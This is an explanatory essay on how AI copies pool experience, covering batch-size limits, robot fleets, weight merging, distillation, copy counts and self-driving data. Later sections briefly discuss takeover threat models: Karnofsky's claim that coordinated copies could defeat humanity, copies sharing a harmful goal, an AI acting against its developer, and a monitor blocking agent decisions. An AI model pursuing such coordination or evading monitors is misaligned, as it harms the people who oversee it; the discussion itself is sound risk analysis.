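A gradient from one example is an unreliable estimate of the true gradient, because much of any one attempt is luck. Averaging over more examples removes some of this noise, but the benefit shrinks as the average gets close to the true gradient. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) shows how to estimate the batch size beyond which adding examples helps little.

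Their argument is easiest to follow for a network with one weight. Let g be the true gradient, s the typical error in a gradient from one example, and h the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. With a batch of B examples and a step size of ε, the average change in the network's error is

change = −ε g² + ½ ε² h (g² + s²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The second is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes worse. Choosing the best ε gives

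improvement per step = (g²/2h) / (1 + (s²/g²)/B)

The ratio s²/g² is called the gradient noise scale. If s, the typical error in a single example's gradient, is a thousand times g, the size of the true gradient, the noise scale is a million. Doubling the batch size B almost doubles the improvement per step when B is far below the noise scale, but achieves almost nothing when B is far above it.

For a whole training run, the same reasoning gives two formulas:

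steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach the target performance, and E_min is the smallest number of examples that could do so. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. If a task has an S_min of 10,000 steps and an E_min of 10 billion examples, its B_crit is one million examples.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
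|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 10.1 billion |
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 1.01 trillion |

If each copy supplies one example per step, the batch size is the number of copies. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 cuts the training time by 89% and uses only 9% more examples. Going from one million to ten million cuts the training time by 45% but uses five and a half times as many examples, so most of the extra examples are wasted. Training takes at least ten billion examples, however many copies there are.

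Training also needs at least 10,000 steps, however many copies run. That takes less than three hours at one second per step, but 27 years if the results of each step take a day to arrive. Developers can make several adjustments from one batch of results, but the later adjustments then rely on the behaviour of an outdated version of the network, which was the problem with the two-hour Dota games.

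McCandlish and colleagues had to assume well-chosen step sizes and a simple error curve, but their formulas matched most of their training runs well. Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 examples, for a network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than ten million for Dota. They usually grew tenfold or more during training. The team expected harder tasks to have larger critical batch sizes, because the examples have less in common, and the results largely fit this. Training can therefore use more copies for a difficult skill than for an easy one.

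Later work supports the idea of a critical batch size, but not the use of the gradient noise scale to predict it. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical size directly by restarting the training of two language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, with different batch sizes. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly during training and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. Model size made little difference, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on the amount of training data and hardly on the size of the model.

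Language models that practise on automatically checked problems also reach a limit on useful batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-weight model on mathematics with eight attempts at each problem. For the same total number of attempts, the model learned equally well with batches of up to 1,024 problems, or about 8,000 attempts, but less well with batches of 2,048 and 4,096 problems. Even below that limit, doubling the batch without also raising the step size increased the number of attempts needed by 67%.

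*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller model began to learn less from each attempt at even smaller batch sizes. It needed 20–45% more attempts to reach the same accuracy with batches of 4,096 than with batches of 512. With eight adjustments per batch, raising the step size lowered the estimated critical batch size from about 9,000 attempts to 2,000. So a few thousand copies may be the most that are useful for practising one kind of mathematics problem. More would probably be useful for a wider mixture of tasks.

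OpenAI Five shows the same trade-off at a larger scale. Early in training, a batch eight times larger reached a given skill level only 2.5 times faster, so it used 3.2 times as much play. Berner and colleagues estimate that training with the smaller batch would have taken five months instead of two. Since simulated games are easy to generate, the extra play was a reasonable way to save three months.

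### Robot fleets

Physical robots cannot speed up time as a simulator can, so they have more to gain from pooling their experience. At Google, between 6 and 14 robot arms made over 800,000 attempts to pick up objects in two months (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*). One network learned from all these attempts to predict whether a movement of the gripper would end in a successful grasp. The arms had slightly different camera positions and their fingers wore down unevenly, so the network could not rely on the quirks of one machine.

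Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), also from Google, reported 96% success at grasping unfamiliar objects after more than 580,000 attempts. A single arm making one attempt a minute, day and night, would have needed 13 months. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that early projects of this kind concentrated on grasping because a robot can detect without human help whether it is holding something. A robot has no equally simple way to check whether it has folded a shirt.

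More recent fleets handle harder tasks, with some human help. *SOP* (2026) describes robots that upload their attempts to a central computer and usually receive new weights within seconds or tens of seconds. People can take over when a robot is about to fail, and the system learns from their corrections. *SOP* calls the benefit of adding robots nearly linear. But *Physical AI* reports that reaching 80% success took 174 minutes with one robot, 127 with two and 72 with four. Four robots were therefore 2.4 times as fast as one but used 66% more experience (288 robot-minutes instead of 174).

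*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on a fleet of up to 96 two-armed robots. People first trained the robots with demonstrations, which gave an average success rate of 36% on five tasks. Human corrections during the robots' own attempts then raised the rate to 81%. From then on, the robots learned only from their own actions, while people reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. When a robot failed, the system searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments that resembled the few seconds before the failure, and trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done in those moments.

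Average success rose to 97%. In the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2. The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data. The trained robots did an average of 17 percentage points better than six people operating the same kind of robot by remote control. However, each task had its own training run, and only the packing task used all 96 robots. Larger fleets generally did better, but they also had more data, because each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size.

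The largest collections of physical experience rely heavily on people. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with handheld grippers, with no robot present. The company Generalist AI reports 270,000 hours in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, the company claimed over half a million hours by the time of its next model, or about 86 years of a person's waking life, and relied on people wearing sensor-equipped pincers.

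More data of this kind helps, but slowly. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) compares models trained on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data. On one type of robot, success at unfamiliar tasks rose from 17% to 23%, 27% and then 44%. If failures kept falling at the rate seen between 5,000 and 30,000 hours, halving the remaining failures would take about 110 times as much data, or 3.4 million hours. The models given more data were also trained with more computation, so data alone may have contributed less than the full improvement. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) likewise found steady gains between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of data from nine types of robot.

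Pooled experience may also make later learning more efficient. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, Generalist AI claims that its model reached 83% success on short tasks after training on five minutes of data for each. It reached 59% with a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no change to its weights. These are the company's own figures for simple tasks. If they are accurate, a model that needed huge amounts of data for its initial training can need very little to learn a new task that resembles the old ones.

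Pooling experience has not yet produced a robot that can do the range of tasks a person can. Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, while AI trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still cannot carry out complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines.

### Merging copies that trained separately

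Gradient averaging requires the machines to exchange a number for every weight at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per number, that is two terabytes per step. Copies in different cities or companies may not have connections fast enough for this, but they can train separately for a while and then merge their weights.

Suppose two copies start from the same weights W, then one trains on law and the other on medicine. Their final weights are W + L and W + M. The changes L and M are called task vectors. A merged model can use the average, W + ½(L + M), or add both changes in full, W + L + M. If the changes are small, their effects on the output roughly add up, so the merged model may perform well in both fields without further training.

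Averaging the copies' weight changes fails when the changes conflict. If one copy's legal training raises a weight by 3 and another's medical training lowers it by 3, the average change is zero and both improvements disappear. Some merging methods discard small changes and, where the signs disagree, keep only the changes in the dominant direction. This reduces interference but loses part of what a copy learned.

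A shared starting point matters because two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order. For example, a tiny network might have two units, each of which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the first unit receives x and the second −x, their outputs add up to the absolute value of x. A second network with the two units swapped computes the same thing. But averaging the two networks' incoming weights gives (+1 − 1)/2 = 0 for both units, so the merged network always outputs zero. Copies with a common starting point usually keep their units in the same roles, at least if they do not train separately for too long.

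DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, merges copies repeatedly during training. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The system then averages the changes, applies the result to the shared model and sends the updated model back to every group. In the original experiments, eight groups that exchanged data only once every 500 steps matched ordinary training. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a language model with ten billion weights, using computers on three continents.

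Merging the copies less often reduces communication, but does not help any copy learn more from an example. The copies also wait longer to benefit from each other's experience, and conflicts between them become more likely the longer they stay separate.

### Learning from use

Chatbots and coding assistants already have far more copies running than any robot fleet, but most of these copies do not learn from one another as they work. A large language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Some assistants keep written notes about a user and reread them later, which helps that user but leaves the weights and all other copies unchanged. Experience from use changes the weights only if the developer collects it and trains a new version.

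Developers collect some of the copies' experience. By 2025 OpenAI was training on conversations from its consumer chatbot unless users opted out, and Anthropic had begun to ask consumers for permission to do the same. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default. This leaves out many of the sessions from which a model could learn most about skilled work, such as those spent on a law firm's negotiations or a bank's internal software.

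Even with permission, a conversation often lacks the information that training needs. A user who asks for a business plan rarely returns a year later to report whether the business survived. Code completion is better suited to training because the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion at once. In September 2025 the maker of the code editor Cursor said it was retraining its completion model on these reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. Acceptance is an imperfect measure, since a programmer may accept code with a hidden error.

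Privacy restricts pooling further, because networks can memorise rare passages and reproduce them for other users. Differential privacy, the best-known technical protection, limits how much any one person's data can change the weights and adds random noise to the combined change. Training can still pick up a lesson that appears in thousands of sessions, but the noise hides one that only a single copy has encountered. Sharing such discoveries would be one of the main advantages of pooling.

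Training on new experience can also make a model lose older skills that it is no longer trained on, because it changes weights those skills depend on. Research on continual learning tries to prevent this. *SOP*, for example, gives every task equal weight and mixes fresh experience with old demonstrations, each making up at least 20% of the examples for a task. This works for a handful of robot tasks, but a general-purpose model would need continued training on a vast number of skills.

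OpenAI Five suggests that repeatedly modifying a trained network can limit its performance in the long run. Berner and colleagues modified the network more than twenty times in ten months so that it could keep learning after changes to the game or the program. Without these modifications, they could not have moved to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against the world champions. But the network's performance eventually levelled off below that of the one they later trained from scratch.

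### Whether pooling can replace efficient learning

If developers solved these problems, a model that learned from all its copies might surpass any person even if it still learned very inefficiently. Suppose a professional career contains 80,000 hours of experience and the model needs 10,000 times as much, or 800 million hours, to learn the same amount. A million copies working around the clock would gather 24 million hours a day, so they would catch up in about 33 days. If the model needed a million times as much experience as a person, it would take about nine years.

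This calculation assumes that the copies all practise one profession. If they were spread evenly over a thousand professions and nothing carried over between them, each profession would take 91 years at the lower ratio. *GE-Act 2.0* offers some evidence that skills carry over. One type of robot had less than two hours of its own data for each of six groups of skills. Expanding the total training data from 300 to 30,000 hours, much of it from other sources, raised success from zero in five of the six groups. Success reached 20% for one of them, flipping objects, which is useful transfer but far from mastery.

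The calculation also depends on a fixed ratio between the amount of data the model needs and the amount a person needs. If that ratio grows with the accuracy required, as it does for a learner with a small b, the model could reach ordinary competence within days and still take years to match an expert. If its error rate has a high floor, adding copies will never bring it to expert level.

Rare situations show both the strength and the weakness of pooling. An event that happens once in ten million working hours will probably never occur in one person's career, but a million copies running around the clock would encounter it about twice a day. If a learner needs a thousand examples of the event, the copies would together collect enough in about 14 months. A person might handle it correctly the first time by reasoning from other experience.

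Whether pooling makes an AI dangerously capable is likely to depend more on how quickly results arrive than on the number of copies. A developer or attacker who wants one narrow skill can assign every copy to it, and if attempts succeed or fail within minutes, pooling can make up for a great deal of inefficient learning. Pooling helps much less with skills such as running a company, because even a million copies would have to wait years for the results of their decisions.

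## Copying a trained model, compared with human teaching

A developer has to train a model only once, however much data the training takes. The result is a file of weights, and any system with enough memory can run a copy that has all the skills of the original. Each new surgeon, however, has to go through medical training individually. If a model needed 10,000 times as much practice as a surgeon and then ran as 100,000 copies, the practice per copy would be a tenth of a surgeon's.

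### How many copies a training budget would run

Copying the file costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes computing power. The standard estimate of how many copies a developer could run starts with a dense model, which uses all of its N weights for every token. To produce one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Training needs those operations too, plus about twice as many to work out how to adjust the weights, which makes 6N per token. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND operations. After training, the same amount of computation would pay for

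6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens of work. The size of the model cancels out.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The compute used to train such a model could generate 45 trillion tokens once it is trained. A copy running continuously at 100 tokens a second produces about 3.2 billion tokens a year, so the same compute could run about 14,000 copies for a year.

This leaves out reinforcement learning, which raises the number. Each token of a practice attempt takes about 2N operations to generate and 6N to learn from, so the same amount of computation would produce four tokens of work instead of three.

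Long tasks reduce the number of copies that can run at once, often by a large factor. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read and written, and rereads them for every new token. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips can do about 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, that would be enough for 54,000 copies at 100 tokens a second. But if each copy has stored 10 gigabytes of intermediate results, only about 2,000 copies fit in the rack's 20.7 terabytes of memory. At 100 tokens a second, each copy also has to read 1 terabyte of those results every second. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so at most 576 copies can run at that speed.

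AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, constantly run into this limit. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on the model marketplace OpenRouter are stored text they have already processed. Epoch AI rates chips by how many agents they could serve with 262,000 tokens of stored text each. By that measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The measure is theoretical, and when Epoch checked it with one large model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output.

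### From thousands of copies to hundreds of millions

A far larger number comes from Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He imagined an AI arriving around 2036 that could do almost anything a person can do from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each.

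That is some 22,000 times the estimate of 14,000 copies, because Karnofsky assumes an AI that needs far more training data. A computer doing 10¹⁴ operations a second could run a dense model with 500 billion weights, which is not an unusual size, at 100 tokens a second. Training that model with 10³⁰ operations would take about 330,000 trillion tokens, 22,000 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. For a given size, a model that learns less efficiently needs a larger training budget, and that budget would run more copies.

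Nobody has that much text. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated the stock of public human writing at around 300 trillion tokens, so nearly all the training data would have to come from simulators, machine-generated problems or the model's own use.

Other estimates use different units. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies at ten words a second. That is about twenty times the 14,000 copies in the earlier estimate, but each copy is slower. Together they would process 45 trillion tokens in about four months, roughly the length of a large training run, so the two estimates nearly agree.

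Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* measures the work done by a model rather than the number of copies. It estimates that GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch combined both methods to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate applies only to tasks the model can do.

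Forecasts for 2027 are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 500 words a second on 6% of its computing power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expects that the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a worldwide estimate based on the supply of chip memory.

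| What would run the copies | Copies | Speed or work of each | Equivalent number at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget for 15 trillion tokens, spent over a year | 14,000 | 100 tokens a second | 14,000 |
| GPT-4's training chips | 300,000 | 10 words a second | 40,000 |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million | One person's working day | 2.2 million |
| 6% of a leading company's computing power, late 2027 | 1 million | 500 words a second | 6.7 million |
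| Memory for AI chips shipped through 2027, worldwide | 33 to 171 million | One agent using a leading model | – |
| Karnofsky's training budget, spent over a year | 300 million | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 300 million, with 500 billion weights |

Companies rarely publish how many copies of a model they run. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That figure excludes Anthropic's customers, and it is twice the number that one Llama-sized training budget would run for a year. A company can add more by buying or renting chips.

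Karnofsky argues that hundreds of millions of copies with only ordinary human skills could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it. His argument assumes that each copy can do whatever a remote worker can, which the sceptic denies. Copying a model lets its existing skills be used on a larger scale but doesn't give it new ones. If a model can't run a military campaign because it had no data to learn from, 300 million copies of it can't either, but 14,000 copies of a model that can break into computers can attack 14,000 networks at once.

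### When training is too expensive for the number of uses

The average cost of using a trained skill is

cost per use = F/n + c

where F is the one-time cost of training, n is the number of uses and c is the cost of running the model once. A skill that costs a billion dollars to train adds one dollar to each of a billion uses, but a million dollars to each of a thousand.

If a person charges h for the same job, the developer recovers the training cost only after F/(h − c) uses. Epoch AI's study of digital workers estimates that GPT-5 can do a debugging task for $1 to $10, while an engineer would take an hour and cost $50 to $100. At $5 for the model and $75 for the engineer, a skill that cost $1 billion to train has to replace about 14 million hours of work to recover that cost, while one that cost $1 million has to replace about 14,000. By Epoch AI's measurements, the cost of running a model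 at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but this does little to lower the total cost per use of a rarely used skill, because most of that cost is F/n.

Many skills have few possible uses, such as maintaining a program that one bank's staff wrote in the 1970s or settling land disputes by the customs of one rural district. Other skills go out of date. Suppose a skill costs $10 million to train and is used 10,000 times a month. Training adds about $8 per use if the skill stays current for ten years, but about $333 if the developer has to repeat the training every three months.

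Patel expects training AI for common office tasks to be worth the cost, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI* he counts software engineering among the jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026, largely because he expects AI to make their work more valuable. The cost of training limits only skills that need expensive training of their own, so it matters less where a model can do an unusual task by reading the instructions.

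A poor return on training does little to stop people from developing harmful skills. Governments routinely pay for abilities they hope never to use. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project in the 1940s and dropped two atomic bombs in the war, or about $1 billion per bomb dropped. A single crime can also bring in enough to cover a training cost of $1 billion. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

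An attacker may not have to pay for the training. Companies want models that find faults in their software, and the same skill helps attackers exploit those faults. An AI that acts against its developer's wishes would also start with skills the developer has already paid for, but it would need money or stolen computing power to acquire new ones.

Cost does stop someone with a small budget who needs a skill that no commercial model has. It also discourages companies from training models in rare skills they have no other reason to develop, some of which might be harmful.

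### Distillation

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether the developer released them or someone stole them, gets all its skills at once. Someone who can only ask the model questions may still be able to copy some of its skills by training another model to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation.

A teacher's output can contain much more information than a plain right answer. Suppose a network looks at a handwritten 2 and gives the digits 2, 3 and 7 raw scores of 10, 5 and 3. A standard formula turns these scores, written z, into probabilities:

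probability of digit i = exp(zᵢ/T) / sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all digits j

At a temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 7 are 99.2%, 0.7% and 0.1%, which is hardly more informative than the label "2". At a temperature of 5, they become 62%, 23% and 15%, so the student can learn that this particular 2 looks rather like a 3 and a little less like a 7.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) tested whether a small network could learn from a large one's outputs. On 10,000 test images of digits, the large network made 67 errors and the small one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the small network learned from the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the small network's general tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6%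 of the threes in the test, although it had never seen one in training. It had learned what threes look like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

A model trained to copy another can need far less data than the original did. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a speech recognition network that was trained on all the available data and identified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly. A second network, trained on only 3% of that data, got 44.5% right when it learned from ordinary labels and 57.0% when it learned from the first network's probabilities.

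Outsiders can usually get only text from a commercial language model, so student models imitate its whole answers. After training its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own solutions, to train six smaller models. R1 solved 79.8% of problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1, solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. For a 32-billion-weight model, imitating R1 worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained another model of that size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it solved only 47%.

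In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on just 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, which would cost well under $100 to rent for that time. The student solved 8 of 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, before this training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when a program made it reason for longer. It could learn so much from 1,000 examples only because its original developer had already trained it on trillions of tokens. The solutions probably taught it to use mathematics it had mostly learned before.

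A student model can also copy a teacher's style without gaining its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the trained models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but more exact tests showed that the models had barely improved at tasks that were rare in the imitation data. Starting with a better base model helped much more than adding examples to imitate.

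The lag between closed and open models, which Patel cites, has grown slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These experiments are better evidence about distillation than the lag is. They suggest that distillation is a cheap and effective way to copy a particular skill if the student model already has good general training. The high price of the original training therefore does little to stop others from acquiring the same skill.

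### Teaching through speech

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that people also teach by a slow form of distillation. A pupil hears what the teacher says and becomes more likely to say it too. People have to teach like this because no two brains have the same wiring. The connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another, so a person's knowledge is lost when they die. Digital computers follow the same instructions exactly, so one set of weights works on any number of them, and copies of a model can pool what they learn.

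Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second in all of them. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, twelve years of schooling at 1,000 hours a year, with someone talking the whole time, conveys about 1.7 billion bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending them would take about 6,500 years at the rate of speech, and 80 seconds over a data-centre connection that carries 100 gigabits a second.

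But the number of bits in a model's weights overstates how much skill they hold. Developers can often halve the precision of the weights with little loss of ability, so many of the bits do nothing useful. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) suggest that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At two bits per weight, the facts in a trillion-weight model would still take 1,600 years to read aloud. Most pupils don't need most of those facts, however, and already know a great deal that a teacher can build on.

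A few seconds of speech can teach something valuable to a listener who knows enough to use it. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis ordered the doctors in his Vienna maternity clinic to wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The death rate among mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. The doctors already knew how to deliver babies, much as the student model in *s1* had already learned most of its mathematics.

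Hinton has also suggested that neural networks may have a better learning method than brains, because a large language model stores far more facts than any person with about a hundredth as many connections. This is consistent with the evidence that models need more data. A brain has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds, so it has to learn from little experience relative to its capacity. A model is trained on trillions of examples and has relatively few weights in which to store what it learns. Models may therefore be better than brains at compressing knowledge but worse at learning from a few examples.

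### What culture adds

Comparing a model with one teacher and one pupil understates human learning, because people also inherit what earlier generations worked out, such as writing, arithmetic and vaccines. Language models depend on this inheritance too, since human writing makes up most of their early training data.

Copying weights preserves a skill perfectly but adds nothing to it, and repeated distillation can lose part of it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare material gradually disappeared, and later models produced nonsense. Mixing in a tenth of the original human text greatly reduced the damage. Other researchers have found that the decline stops if developers keep all the old data and add the machine-made text to it. Checking the text with a strict verifier also helps, as the training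 of models to do mathematics shows. So copies can accumulate knowledge too, but only if developers give them new information and filter out their mistakes.

People do some of this filtering without planning to. A pupil may notice that a method doesn't work and drop it, or may misunderstand it and improve it by accident. Rival firms and laboratories test one another's claims. But this is slow and unreliable. Doctors used bloodletting for some two thousand years, and most of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his advice to disinfect their hands.

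People also keep using different approaches because they learn from different teachers. Derex and Boyd (2016) asked small groups to invent a virtual medicine by combining ingredients. When everyone in a group could see everyone else's results, members soon settled on the same approach. Groups with only occasional contact explored several approaches, later combined them and made better medicines. Perfect and immediate sharing can therefore slow discovery, even though it spreads each success faster.

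Developers can make copies behave differently by giving them different instructions or some separate training, but deeper similarities may remain. Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

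Copies of a model share its mistakes, which changes the risk of using many of them. Suppose a thousand copies guard a thousand companies' networks, and a trick has a 1% chance of fooling a copy. If the copies fail independently, the trick fools about ten of them. If they are identical and receive the same input, it has a 99% chance of fooling none and a 1% chance of fooling all. The average is ten in both cases, but when the copies are identical, an attacker can privately test tricks on one copy until one works, then use it against all thousand. Ordinary software has the same weakness. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

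Rare faults also become frequent when many copies of a model run at once. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by the company's agents in August 2026, but the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the system blocked over 20,000.

A harmful goal would spread in the same way. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best AIs, about ten minds would in effect decide almost everything. Copies of a model with a harmful goal would probably all have it from the start, so they would not need to find others who shared their aims, as human conspirators do. This uniformity would also help defenders, who could study one copy in a laboratory and use any weakness they found against the rest.

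## Self-driving cars and rare situations

Driving shows that a learner can have plenty of data and still improve slowly. Cars can record their surroundings all day, yet Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009 and is now the company Waymo, did not open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. By autumn 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars in roughly 15 American cities.

LeCun has long used driving as evidence that AI lacks something basic. In *Learning From Observation*, he says many people learn to drive fairly safely in 20 hours, while machines need hundreds of thousands of hours if they imitate human drivers, or millions if they learn by trial and error. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*, the machine has to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learns not to. He thinks people avoid this because they already have a model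 of the world in their heads.

A learner who takes 20 hours of driving lessons at an average of 25 miles an hour covers 500 miles. A 16-year-old has also been awake for about 93,000 hours, so the table compares the companies' mileage with both figures.

| Driving | Miles | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars with no driver, to June 2026 | 271 million | 540,000 times | 120 times |
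| Tesla owners supervising the company's software, to the end of 2025 | About 7 billion | 14 million times | 3,000 times |
| Waymo's simulator, by the early 2020s | More than 20 billion | 40 million times | 8,600 times |

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates the gap at three to four orders of magnitude or more, even after counting the teenager's whole life, which fits the last two rows. Steven Byrnes, in a discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, agrees that it is unfair to compare the lessons alone with Waymo's data. Mileage is also only a rough measure of the systems' training data, because most miles are uneventful, developers train on a selection, and Waymo's cars covered most of their driverless miles after they could already drive well.

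### Why rare situations take so much data

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Engineers call situations like this the long tail. Each kind is very rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet keeps encountering new ones.

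Suppose a company sorts the unusual situations its cars meet into kinds. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next situation will be of a kind the company has never recorded:

chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (situations seen)

If a self-driving car's log contains 10,000 situations and 300 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next situation is of a kind not in the log is about 3%. This is because a situation picked at random from the log has a 300 in 10,000 chance of being the only example of its kind, in which case the rest of the log would not have included that kind.

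How fast this chance falls depends on how common the different kinds are. Suppose the frequency of the kind ranked r falls as r^−a, with a above 1, as happens roughly with many things that people count. After n situations, the log will probably contain the kinds with a frequency above about 1/n, which are those ranked up to about n^(1/a). Adding up the frequencies of all kinds ranked beyond R gives a total proportional to R^(1−a). With R = n^(1/a), the chance of a new kind is therefore proportional to

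n^−(1 − 1/a)

| a | Effect of 100 times as much data | Data needed to cut the chance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chance falls 22-fold | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 10-fold | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 4.6-fold | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.1 | 1.5-fold | 100 billion times as much |

This is the learning curve with a small b, where b = 1 − 1/a, but here the slope comes from the world rather than the learning method. There is no agreed value of a for driving, partly because it depends on how finely someone divides situations into kinds.

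With a = 2, after a million unusual situations, the next one has about a 0.07% chance of being a new kind. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, which Waymo reports exceeding, and meets an unusual situation every 1,000 miles. It will meet a new kind about three times a week. If the fleet and its log of unusual situations both grow a hundredfold, the chance that each unusual situation is a new kind drops to a tenth of what it was, but the fleet meets new kinds ten times as often. A growing company can therefore have more embarrassing incidents even as its cars get safer per mile.

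With a = 2, a learner that needs 1,000 examples of each kind of situation will be unprepared for about 32 times as large a share of situations as one that needs a single example, after the same amount of driving. People often handle a new kind of situation correctly the first time they meet it. How well AI does this depends on how well it generalises.

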